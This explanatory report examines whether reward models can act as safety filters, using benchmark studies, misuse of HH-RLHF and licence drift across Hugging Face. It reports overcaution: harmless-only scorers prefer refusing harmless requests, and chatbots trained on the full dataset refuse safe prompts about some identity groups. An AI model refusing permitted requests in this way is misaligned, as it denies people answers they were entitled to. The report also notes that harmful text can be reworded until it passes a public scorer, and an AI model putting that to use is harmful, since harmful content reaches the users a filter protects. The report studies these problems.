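On dangerous prompts, the models trained only on helpfulness data preferred the refusal about 4 times in 1,800 comparisons. The models trained only on harmlessness data preferred it 95.78% of the time, but they also favored refusing nearly every harmless request that looked unsafe. Models trained on either kind of data alone did not learn to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that look unsafe.

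Training on both parts helped, but the mixed models still preferred the dangerous answer more often than not. One likely reason is that HH-RLHF has over two and a half times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so the mixed models learned mostly from comparisons labelled without regard to harm. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the pairs that at least one of the two specialised models ranked correctly, the mixed model also ranked 87% correctly for offensive prompts but only 43% for dangerous ones. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models, which leaves less room to place a cut-off.

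Size made a large difference to the mixed models in the SmolLM2 family. The smallest, with 135 million parameters, scored 15% on dangerous prompts, while the largest, with 1.7 billion, scored 69%. The three mixed GPT-2 models differed less, ranging from 38% to 47%. The helpful-only version of the 1.7-billion SmolLM2 model scored 0%. At least in the SmolLM2 family, a bigger model seems to make better use of safety labels when it has them, but without them it seems only to become a more consistent judge of helpfulness.

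To look for the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons (individual units in the network) that were most active on helpfulness data in the helpful-only models and on harmlessness data in the harmless-only models. They ablated the top 10% in each case, meaning they set those neurons' output to zero.

After ablation, accuracy on dangerous prompts fell from 96% to 72% in the harmless-only models and rose from 0.2% to 14% in the helpful-only ones. On harmless prompts that look unsafe, accuracy rose in the harmless-only models and fell in the helpful-only ones. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the ablated neurons support the objective the model was trained on and often suppress the other one.

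The improvement by itself isn't strong evidence for the second half of that conclusion, that the selected neurons were suppressing the models' ability to recognise harm. In both kinds of model, all eight safety results moved towards chance, as any sort of damage would be expected to cause. A scorer that is wrong 99.8% of the time is almost certain to improve when damaged. The selected neurons do clearly matter to the models' behaviour, since ablating randomly chosen neurons had less effect.

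In the next experiment, about half of the selected neurons were shared by the helpful-only and harmless-only models, compared with about 30% for a random selection. Ablating these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy on safety tests by 10 points, while ablating those found in only one of the specialised models lowered it by at most about 1 point.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested what the shared neurons do by copying those neurons' activity into the mixed model, first from the helpful-only model and separately from the harmless-only model (activation patching). They scored a test +1 if both patches moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on safety tests was −0.5, against +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two patches tended to have opposite effects on those tests. The average on helpfulness tests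 was close to zero (−0.039), so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the safety tests.

The study's main limit is scale. Its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, many times fewer than the leading reward models, and all the training data came from one dataset. The weak results for mixed training may well not hold for larger models trained on better data. The result for helpful-only training looks more reliable, since RewardBench shows the same pattern in SteamSHP-XL (3 billion parameters) and PKU-Alignment's reward model (7 billion).

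### General-purpose scorers do much better

Few developers choosing a reward model today would pick SteamSHP, and the leading general-purpose models behave quite differently on harmful content. Lambert and colleagues found in 2024 that the top models in their ranking had evidently learned from safety data and could still handle harmless prompts containing alarming words. ArmoRM scored at least 93% on the dangerous, offensive and should-refuse sets, and 87% on the harmless prompts. OpenAssistant's version 2, whose card recommends it for detecting toxic responses by ranking them, also did respectably on most sets, so that recommendation has some basis.

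Malik and colleagues made the test harder in RewardBench 2. Its safety part has 450 prompts, each with one refusal and three responses that comply, and the scorer has to rank the refusal first. Among the 21 top models they list, safety scores range from 88.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chat model which they prompted to act as a judge, to 96.9% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second series scores 96.7%. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models averaged 11% on the same test.

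The correct response in RewardBench 2's safety test is always a refusal, so a model that preferred refusals everywhere would score well. The harmless-only models come close to doing this. Despite their small size, they scored nearly 70% on the test, but they scored 6% on harmless prompts that look unsafe. A high safety score therefore shows that a model recognises refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model would also prefer a refusal to a good answer.

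RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, includes 284 harmful prompts that deserve a refusal and 157 harmless ones that deserve an answer. For the harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers. For the harmless ones, GPT-4o wrote both the proper answers and, when instructed to be over-cautious, the unnecessary refusals.

The overall safety scores of the top 20 models run from 78.9% to 95.7%. An overall score also limits how low a model's score on either the harmful or the harmless prompts can be. The best model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, must have scored at least 88% on the harmless prompts, even if it made no mistakes on the harmful ones and the average counts every prompt equally, so it can't be a blanket refuser. By the same calculation, the model with 78.9% could have scored as low as 41% on the harmless prompts, so its overall score is much weaker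 evidence of how well it handles them.

Averaging the two halves can hide a large gap between them. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models scored 8.31% on one half and 91.72% on the other, which average to 50%, the same as guessing. Their harmless-only models average 54%. Readers need both scores to see how a scorer treats harmful content.

Liu and colleagues also varied the style of the responses, since reward models often favour long or neatly formatted text. They wrote each response in a short version, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and lists. In the hard comparisons, the worse response has the more attractive style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets only 46.6% of these right across all subjects, which is worse than guessing. It does much better on safety, where its overall score of 95.7% means it got at least 87% of the hard comparisons right. Adding detail or formatting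 to a harmful answer therefore rarely made it beat a plain refusal.

Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness scores that NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives to good and bad responses. The two groups separated clearly only in safety and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. This is probably just because the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is easier to spot than an error in a proof.

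NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 95.1% on RewardBench's safety section without explicit safety labels. Its results may differ from those of the helpful-only models because of the starting model. NVIDIA built on one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova started from small language models with little or no safety training. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of starting model strongly affects a reward model's scores, and that abilities from its earlier training appear to carry over. The people who rated responses for NVIDIA may also have marked down harmful ones without being told to. Training only on helpfulness is therefore a good reason to test a scorer on harmful prompts, but it isn't enough to predict how the scorer will behave.

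The best general-purpose scorers are good enough to be useful for safety tasks that only involve ranking. If a chatbot generates eight responses to a dangerous request and one is a refusal, such a scorer will usually rank the refusal first.

### From a good ranking to a filter

Screening is a harder job, and even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee that a scorer can do it. Imagine a scorer that always puts the harmless response to a prompt exactly 2 points above the harmful one, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Now let the offset c(x) vary between prompts according to a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the developer sets the cut-off so that it blocks 5% of harmless responses, the share of harmful responses it catches is

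Φ(2/s − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in the tail. With s = 0.5, the filter catches 99% of harmful responses. With s = 1 it catches 64%, and with s = 2 only 26%. A pairwise benchmark would give all three scorers the same perfect result.

Published safety scores don't show how much the offsets vary in real scorers, but there are signs that the variation can be large. In figures from Amazon's Rufus-Air team, the rejected responses in one dataset scored about 16 points higher on average than the chosen responses in another. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of many reward models and found that the distributions varied widely in shape and that few were centred on zero. A cut-off that suits one model is therefore unlikely to suit another.

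RewardBench 2 contains one test of the distances between scores. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This test compares scores only within a single prompt and does not involve harmful content. Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict performance in use. Across 113 reward models, they found a strong correlation (0.87) between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-n selection, but the tasks covered mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions, and none measured safety.

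The pairs in these benchmarks are also easier to separate than the answers a real filter handles. On harmful prompts, the alternative to the harmful answer is usually a refusal, and refusals tend to look alike. A real filter has to separate harmful answers from ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which make up most of its traffic. RewardBench's Do Not Answer set comes a little closer to this task, since the better response only has to be harmless. Several scorers that do well elsewhere drop sharply on it. OpenAssistant's version 2 falls to 40%, and GPT-4o gets 58%, compared with 93% on offensive prompts.

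Developers of guard models test how much harmful content a filter catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which is what matters for screening. *Iris Content Guard* (November 2026), for example, set a cut-off for each model that flagged at most 5% of safe items, then measured the share of harmful items the model caught. The paper's own guard model caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the runner-up caught 65.7%. A GLM model had the second-best F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. It scored 81.3% on F1 but caught only 48.3% of harmful responses under the 5% limit.

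The drop from 81.3% to 48.3% is informative, although it is reasonable to be wary of a ranking in which the developers' own model comes first. The researchers used these models to judge harm directly, and a model can be good at judging whether content is safe or unsafe while its scores work poorly with a strict cut-off. They attribute their own model's result partly to explicit training to output scores. A reward model trained only to rank responses has not had this training, so there is even less reason to assume that its scores would work with a strict cut-off.

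A 5% limit on false positives may also be too high. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, and that a filter performs as well as the best one in that test. Out of 100,000 responses, it would catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Pairwise benchmarks don't reveal this problem because each pair contains a worse response by design, so they never test the scorer on a long run of harmless text.

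Filters also have to work against people who try to get around them. The closest test of this in these benchmarks is LLMBar, a set of pairs in RewardBench where the worse response is often well written but answers a slightly different question. SteamSHP-XL scores between 22% and 36% on LLMBar's four adversarial sets, so it usually prefers the polished but wrong response. ArmoRM scores between 66% and 77%, well below its scores on safety. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models do about as badly as SteamSHP-XL, at 21% to 41%, while their harmless-only models score 64% to 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust to deceptive responses, but a scorer that simply gives low scores to eager answers might get the same results.

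In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with a factual error. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect version's score to 4.66. Padding like this matters in a ranking only if it lifts a bad response above a better one, but with a fixed cut-off it only has to lift the response above the cut-off. Because the scorer is public, someone can also download it and keep rewording harmful text until the text passes the filter.

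## Documented cases of use outside the stated limits

The clearest documented case of people disregarding a publisher's limit involves a dataset, HH-RLHF. Anthropic advises against training chatbots to imitate the responses in it, but several teams have done so. In other cases, developers used a general-purpose reward model to judge harm, a use its publisher had either recommended or not mentioned. No clear public case is known of anyone using SteamSHP, or another scorer trained only on helpfulness, to filter text for safety or to certify a model as safe.

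### Judging harm with a general-purpose reward model

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (September 2025), Piyush Pant of Saarland University looked for the best way to make a small language model safer and more helpful. Pant chose Meta's 350-million-parameter OPT-350M because start-ups and student groups often can't use anything larger. The study compares four versions of the model: the original, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one after direct preference optimization (DPO), and one after SFT followed by DPO. SFT trains a model to reproduce example responses, while DPO trains it on comparisons between responses.

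Pant tested the four versions on 100 prompts from HH-RLHF's test data. Fifty came at random from the helpfulness part, and Pant drew the other 50 from prompts in the harmlessness part that contained "kill", "murder" or "rape". Each version gave one response of at most 50 tokens per prompt, and version 2 of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model scored all 400 responses. Pant counted a response to a harmful prompt as harmful if it scored below −3, and a response to any other prompt as helpful if it scored above −2.

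| Version of OPT-350M | Harmless responses, out of 50 | Mean score on harmful prompts | Helpful responses, out of 50 | Mean score on helpful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 (42%) | −3.60 | 11 (22%) | −2.89 |
| SFT | 24 (48%) | −3.52 | 28 (56%) | −1.32 |
| DPO | 18 (36%) | −3.58 | 23 (46%) | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 22 (44%) | −3.68 | 33 (66%) | −1.15 |

SFT alone beat the last version on harmlessness by two responses, although Pant's abstract reports that the last version did best on every metric. The best and worst versions differ on harmlessness by only six responses (12 percentage points), and the original and last versions differ by one. If the responses are independent, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even the largest gap could easily be chance. On helpfulness, the original and last versions differ by 22 responses,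 which is too large a gap to put down to chance.

The cut-off for harm is also questionable. Pant set it at −3 after reading a range of responses and finding that harmful ones consistently scored below −4 and benign ones between about −2 and +1. But on the harmful prompts, all four versions average between −3.5 and −3.7, which also falls between those two ranges. These averages could come from two well-separated groups of responses, but if many responses score close to −3, moving the cut-off slightly would change which version looks safest.

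The four averages on harmful prompts are also oddly close, differing by only 0.16, compared with 1.74 on helpful prompts. The versions may have been about equally harmful, or the scorer may give a low score to almost anything that follows a question about murder (a prompt offset). Scoring one standard refusal on each of the 50 prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

Responses can also score low for reasons unrelated to harm. Pant acknowledges that the original model often gave empty, incomplete or irrelevant responses, which scored very low. The cut-off therefore counts an empty reply to a question about murder as harmful, although it is only useless. If three of the original model's 29 "harmful" responses were empty, reclassifying them as harmless would tie that model with the SFT version for first place.

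OpenAssistant's card for version 2 suggests detecting toxic responses by ranking them, which fits Pant's purpose, and doesn't mention the fixed cut-off, so Pant broke no stated limit. Pant also had reasons for choosing the model. The study couldn't use GPT-4 as a judge because of limits on how often it could call it, and Pant considered ordinary toxicity classifiers brittle and noted that the reward model's training data included HH-RLHF. But the card's suggestion lent support to a test for which the model was poorly suited. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* quotes an official RewardBench 2 safety score of 36.7% for the OpenAssistant model, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

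The Rufus-Air project at Amazon relied more heavily on its reward model, a Skywork model whose scores shaped how the assistant behaved. Skywork neither recommends nor advises against using its models for safety work, as Rufus-Air did. This use is better supported than Pant's because the Skywork model does well on safety benchmarks, and both those benchmarks and training mostly compare responses to the same prompt.

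### Training chatbots to imitate HH-RLHF

Pant did go against a stated limit at an earlier step. According to Pant's description of the method, the SFT version was trained on HH-RLHF's chosen responses, a use that Anthropic's dataset card rules out. Pant describes the dataset as "particularly well-suited" to both supervised and preference-based training, and treats the chosen responses as examples of safe and helpful output.

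Pant encountered the reason for the warning while reading through the data, where many pairs had a chosen response that was as harmful as the rejected one, or nearly so. Pant calls this noise and suggests it is one reason the DPO version gave harmful responses. But much of it follows from how Bai and colleagues collected the data, since a chosen response only had to be the less harmful of two. SFT is more vulnerable to this problem than DPO because it uses the chosen response as an example of a good answer in its own right.

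Larger projects had done the same thing two years earlier. One was Koala, a chatbot that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) lists about 160,000 HH-RLHF examples in the training data, more than from any other source. The researchers included them partly for "additional safety protections".

Koala's developers attached a marker to each response, along the lines of "a helpful answer" or "an unhelpful answer", trained the model on both kinds, and used the positive marker when running the finished chatbot. This keeps rejected responses from being presented as good ones, but a chosen response that is merely less harmful than the alternative still gets the positive marker.

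Geng and colleagues had about 100 people compare Koala with other chatbots on quality and correctness, so the results are weak evidence of whether the safety data worked. The raters slightly preferred a version trained without HH-RLHF and the other public datasets, although the difference may not be significant. The team told people not to use Koala outside research, and they screened the public demo's live output with OpenAI's purpose-built moderation filter rather than relying on the training data alone.

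MosaicML, now part of Databricks, aimed its models at businesses. In May 2023 it released MPT-7B-Instruct, for following short instructions, and MPT-7B-Chat, for conversation, both fine-tuned partly on HH-RLHF. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, the developers liked the commercial licence of Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers written by Databricks employees, but wanted more data. Adding part of HH-RLHF quadrupled the size of the dataset.

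MosaicML's *Dataset Card for "dolly_hhrlhf"* reports that 44,496 of the 59,310 training examples (75%) came from HH-RLHF. MosaicML filtered these examples first, and how much that reduced the risk depends on what the filter removed. The company published the combined dataset for others to train on and released MPT-7B-Instruct under a licence that allows commercial use (MosaicML, 2023).

The developers of all three chatbots used HH-RLHF in a way that Anthropic's dataset card advises against, though Koala's markers partly mitigate this. This judgment is based on the card's later wording. Publishers can edit a card at any time, so someone who downloaded HH-RLHF in early 2023 may have read a different text. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the developers read a warning and ignored it.

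Researchers also routinely train on the chosen responses. "Direct Preference Optimization", the paper that introduced DPO, did so with HH-RLHF before applying DPO, and other researchers have copied the procedure. By late 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF, but that count includes reward models, which Anthropic wants people to train, so it doesn't measure misuse.

### What this training does to safety

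Khaoula Chehbouni, Jonathan Colaço Carr and colleagues examined the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a paper presented at the language-technology conference NAACL in April 2025. They sorted by hand a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen responses in the harmlessness part.

In only 11.8% of the conversations did the model decline for safety reasons or explain why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a row of punctuation marks. The other 43.7% were harmful because the model did what the request asked or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group. The researchers judged each conversation only once, so a second reader might well classify some borderline cases differently. Still, a chatbot that imitated this part of the data perfectly would respond harmfully to about two in five of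 its red-teaming prompts.

The same dataset also covers much more than Pant could find with three keywords. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the red-teaming prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, drugs, privacy and harmful pranks. One group consisted of irrelevant prompts that no one would expect to produce harm, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

To see what models learn from this data, they trained three older language models that had little prior safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every example whose prompt mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Every version went through one round of SFT on the chosen responses and two rounds of DPO.

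The researchers then generated 25 responses to each of XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The table shows the percentage of responses counted as refusals.

| Model | Unsafe prompts: helpful only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered | Safe prompts: helpful only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 61.2 | 49.2 | 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.2 |
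| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.3 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 | 0.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 |

Every model refused far more unsafe prompts after training on the full dataset than after training on the helpfulness part, but some of those refusals were probably just confusion, so the result is weaker evidence against Anthropic's warning than it first appears. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% for the helpful-only version. The researchers also noticed more replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand", which a phrase search counts as refusals. Even with those included, the three models failed to refuse between 37% and 56% of the time.

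The experiment can't isolate the effect of the training that Anthropic warned about, because every version had both SFT and DPO. Pant's SFT version is a more direct test, and it beat the original by three responses on a doubtful measure. It is still unclear whether imitation alone makes a chatbot more harmful.

The audit does show a different kind of damage, which is that refusal rates for safe prompts varied widely with the identity group mentioned. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young".

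The researchers link this to the training data, where terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness part. Removing examples with identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, so part of the change may come from having less safety data. The differences between groups are harder to explain by the amount of safety data, since the prompts were otherwise the same, although the original models' biases may also have contributed. A business that fine-tuned a chatbot on this data for safety could end up with one that refuses ordinary questions about some of its customers.

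Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the HH-RLHF dataset as a benchmark for methods of training on human preferences, or cited the work as background. People who treat the dataset as a general-purpose test set have less reason to look for advice on using it safely.

### Why no SteamSHP case has surfaced

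The public evidence on SteamSHP and harmful content consists of benchmark results, and nobody's safety depended on those. A case of misuse would require someone to rely on SteamSHP's scores, for instance by deleting low-scoring text from a training set to remove abuse, or by presenting a high average score as proof that a chatbot is safe.

One reason for the lack of cases may be that few people use SteamSHP. Stanford NLP's page for the Large version has shown as few as 75 downloads in a month. But download figures are a poor guide to use, because a company can download the model once and run it for years, or get a copy elsewhere. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, has offered it through Hugging Face's catalogue entry *stanfordnlp-steamshp-flan-t5-large*.

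Filtering also leaves little evidence because it removes text. A company that filters its training data can keep the original data, the script and the scores private. If it releases a model, the model card may mention "quality filtering" without naming the scorer, which an outsider would struggle to identify. Live filters are just as hard to detect. A user who receives an abusive reply can't tell whether a filter passed it or there was no filter. Stanford NLP wouldn't know either, since the reward model runs on the operator's computers and sends nothing back.

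Use of SteamSHP outside its stated limits would most likely appear in a public script that loads the model by name, a dataset with a column of its scores, or the methods section of a paper. Even these might not show whether the use broke those limits if the developer's purpose is unclear.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence about whether companies have used SteamSHP as a safety filter. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 companies have done so and that each had a 5% chance of leaving a public trace. The chance that none left a trace is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The lack of cases is decent evidence that academic researchers rarely use it this way. If five academic teams had done so, each with a 50% chance of describing the filter in a paper, the chance of finding no trace would be only 3%. The lack of cases is also stronger evidence about certification than about filtering, since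 there is little point in certifying a model as safe without telling anyone.

Pant reported the scorer, the cut-offs and the keywords, and published the code and evaluation data, so others can find the weaknesses. A company that used a scorer the same way in private would escape criticism. The public cases therefore overrepresent people who document their work, and can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

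### Two image scorers with a longer paper trail

Out-of-scope use is better documented for image scorers. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a caption fits an image. In the model card, OpenAI put any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, nevertheless used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and the generator's public code included a safety filter that also relied on CLIP. The filter compared each new image with a fixed list of concepts and blocked it if any similarity score passed a preset cut-off.

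The card rules out this use, and anyone could confirm from the code that it occurred. A developer would do something similar with SteamSHP, taking a score built for another purpose and adding a threshold. CLIP was better suited to filtering than SteamSHP because it had at least learned to recognise many of the things the filter was meant to catch.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes very large image datasets, invites the use of its aesthetic predictor to select training images. It built the predictor to estimate how highly people would rate an image's appearance, and used it to pick out attractive images. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a set of images that scored at least 5. The predictor was based on human ratings from 1 to 10, so a 5 had a meaning on that scale, which a Bradley-Terry score lacks. This use is publicly documented because LAION released the filtered sets and the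 developers named the one they used. For version 2 of Stable Diffusion, they removed sexual images using a separate classifier with its own cut-off, and used the aesthetic score only to assess appearance.

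## How restrictions disappear as models are passed on

A scope restriction reaches a downstream user only if someone passes it on. People who copy, fine-tune or list a released reward model, or build it into software, decide how much of the original card to keep, often without thinking about it. A licence is more likely to be passed on than advice, because Hugging Face displays it as a short label that other sites can copy automatically. A warning like Stanford NLP's against detecting toxicity has no such label.

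### Copies and catalogue entries

A full copy of a model card keeps the warning, at least at first. The English copy of Stanford NLP's SteamSHP-XL card on the site ATYUN and the Chinese translation on the code-sharing site GitCode both include the sentence about toxicity. GitCode also puts an AI-written summary of the card at the top of the page, which gives the model's two recommended uses and its 72.8% accuracy but omits the warning.

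Copies also go out of date. ATYUN's copy still includes a line saying that a paper will be out "soon". That line is missing from GitCode's copy, so ATYUN's probably comes from an earlier version of the card. If Stanford NLP strengthened its warning, people reading either copy wouldn't know.

A catalogue entry can avoid this problem by linking to the original card, but readers then have to click through to see the warning. Hugging Face lists SteamSHP-Large this way in the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The entry, last updated in July 2023, gives the licence as Apache 2.0 and refers readers to the original card for the model's limitations and biases. It describes SteamSHP only as a "pre-trained language model" for turning one text into another. This generic wording probably comes from a template. The entry doesn't contain the words "helpful", "preference" or "reward", so readers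 can't tell from it that the model is a scorer or what its scores leave out.

The entry contains nothing false, and its link leads to the current warning, but the only term of use on the page is the licence, which permits any purpose. A company that approves models by checking their licences would find nothing to stop it from using SteamSHP as a toxicity filter.

A short label can even lose part of the licence. Zhu, Frick and colleagues release the reward model *Starling RM 34B* under Apache 2.0 on the condition that nobody uses the dataset to compete with OpenAI. That condition is a sentence on the model card, so a catalogue that shows only "Apache-2.0" would make the permission look unconditional.

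### One reward model and its descendants

Hugging Face's public pages are detailed enough to trace one restriction, a ban on commercial use, through a family of reward models. The family starts with sfairXC's *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1*, released in 2024 under the label cc-by-nc-4.0, which rules out commercial use. sfairXC built the model on Meta's Llama 3 and explains on the model card that the licence comes from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset by PKU-Alignment. The card recommends the model for RLHF and excludes no other task. FsfairX has had as many as 12,240 downloads in a month.

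Whoever uploaded *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM clone* kept the model card's text but not its licence label. The text describes the licence as "derived from" PKU-Alignment's dataset without naming the licence, so a reader would have to look up the dataset to learn that commercial use is a problem.

A fine-tuned version of FsfairX lost more. The card for scottsuk0306's *easylm-helpsteer-rm-FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1* names FsfairX as the parent and reports the learning rate, the number of graphics processors and accuracy to four decimal places, but its "Intended uses & limitations" section contains only "More information needed". The card also lists the training data as "an unknown dataset", although the model's name suggests HelpSteer. Training software can record its own settings, but the developer has to supply the intended uses.

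The best-known descendant is ArmoRM, which has the highest overall score (89.0) in the RewardBench ranking on its card. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, name FsfairX as the parent but label ArmoRM with the Llama 3 licence and omit FsfairX's non-commercial label.

This may not have been carelessness. FsfairX has two sources with their own terms, Meta's model and PKU-Alignment's dataset, but a Hugging Face model normally shows only one licence. sfairXC chose the dataset's terms for the label, while Wang and colleagues chose the base model's. The two teams also seem to overlap, since two of ArmoRM's developers wrote papers that sfairXC asks users to cite. People can relicense their own work, but they couldn't waive PKU-Alignment's terms if those terms bind a model trained on the data, and that legal question is far from settled.

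The copy called *aromarm clone* drops even the Llama label. Its card contains only an automatic Hugging Face notice that the metadata is missing and a line naming the ArmoRM repository it copies. A ban on commercial use has thus been replaced first by Meta's terms and then by no stated terms. The two clones had 11 and 5 downloads in a month, so they are unlikely to mislead many people. ArmoRM matters much more because many developers use it.

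A catalogue can also add a claim the publisher never made. PromptLayer's *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1* keeps the non-commercial label but advertises the model's "extensive safety features". sfairXC reports only a score of 88.76% on RewardBench's safety section, which tests ranking. For someone looking for a safety filter, that claim is worse than a missing warning, because it presents the model as suited to a job nobody has shown it can do.

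### Looser licences and shorter cards

Most of these changes also appear in much larger numbers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (August 2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each to the parent named in its tags. In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs (about 48,000), the child's licence differed from its parent's.

The researchers then checked, for every two licences, which one more often replaced the other, and searched for the single ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fitted the results. If the changes were random, no ordering could fit much more than half of them, but the best one fitted 84%. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences come early in this ordering and Apache 2.0 comes later, so children tend to have looser terms than their parents, a pattern called licence drift.

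Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, to include a copy of the agreement. But when a derived model's licence changes, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's limits on use.

The drift isn't uniform. The MIT licence comes before Apache 2.0 in the ordering although both are permissive, and one non-commercial licence comes after both. The 85% of pairs with no change are also hard to interpret, because many parents already had permissive licences that left nothing to loosen. The share of restrictively licensed parents whose children drop the restriction would be more useful, but the study doesn't report it.

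Where both parent and child have a card, the child's is also shorter, by about 5,000 characters on average, which is roughly half the length of the parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appears in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) but not in those of merged or compressed models, which suggests that fine-tuning software writes it. Models fine-tuned from the same parent also have metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's. Shared software that fills in the same fields and leaves the same ones blank would help to explain this.

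This is the best evidence available on what happens to advice in cards, but it is indirect because the researchers measured length, not whether warnings survived. A child model's card could drop a long table of results and keep the warning, or link to the parent's card and rely on readers to follow the link. Still, losing half the text makes a warning near the bottom of a long card less likely to survive.

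### Code libraries

Many developers come across reward models through a software library, whose documentation may describe their uses in general terms. SGLang, for example, is a program that runs models on a server. The *Reward Models* section of its manual describes them as "often used in reinforcement learning or content moderation tasks" and lists five supported models, two of them from Skywork, each with a short description but no licence or limits on use. Skywork doesn't recommend its models for moderation, but a developer who picks one from this list could easily assume that moderation is a normal use for it.

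The manual for vLLM, a similar program, describes reward models more carefully. Its *Reward Usages* calls a reward model a proxy for human preferences. But vLLM runs most of these models under a task named "classify", and sfairXC's sample code loads FsfairX through a function named "sentiment-analysis". These names make sense to programmers because a scorer and a classifier can share the same kind of output layer, but they also make a preference score look like a judgment of the text itself.

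Developers can also get a model through a library without visiting the model's page. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.models.reward.skywork model* documents a component that downloads Skywork's reward model from Hugging Face.

### Finished applications

The chain ends in an application whose users may not know that it contains a reward model. No study has traced advice on use this far, but a research group at Queen's University in Canada has traced licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (September 2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models.

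To find applications, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name. A name might appear only in a comment, so they converted each file into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and checked it against about 11,000 patterns that show a program running a model. They found 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models.

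They took the licences of datasets and models from the labels on Hugging Face. For the applications, they downloaded each repository's licence and notice files and scanned them with ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence texts. They then sorted the licences into categories, including "ML licences", which are written for machine-learning models and often limit their use. Finally, they checked each pair of linked licences against a licence compatibility table.

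Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) failed this check. In 85% of the failures, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an ML licence. Only 0.4% of the applications that used a model with an ML licence had an ML licence.

The table compares that figure with the licences of applications in general, using percentages from the same audit. The comparison is useful because, on its own, the figure looks like mass disregard for use restrictions. Copyleft and share-alike licences both require derived works to keep the same or similar terms, but copyleft is stricter.

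| Licence category of the model | Applications in the same category | Category's share of all application licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| ML licence | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Applications built on permissive models are permissive 91.9% of the time, barely more than applications overall. Developers mostly put a permissive licence on their code whatever model they use, so permissive terms aren't passed on more reliably than others. Copyleft is a partial exception, perhaps because programmers have dealt with it in ordinary software for decades. With ML licences, most developers probably never considered the model's terms, rather than reading them and deciding to drop them.

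### Does a new label mean a broken licence?

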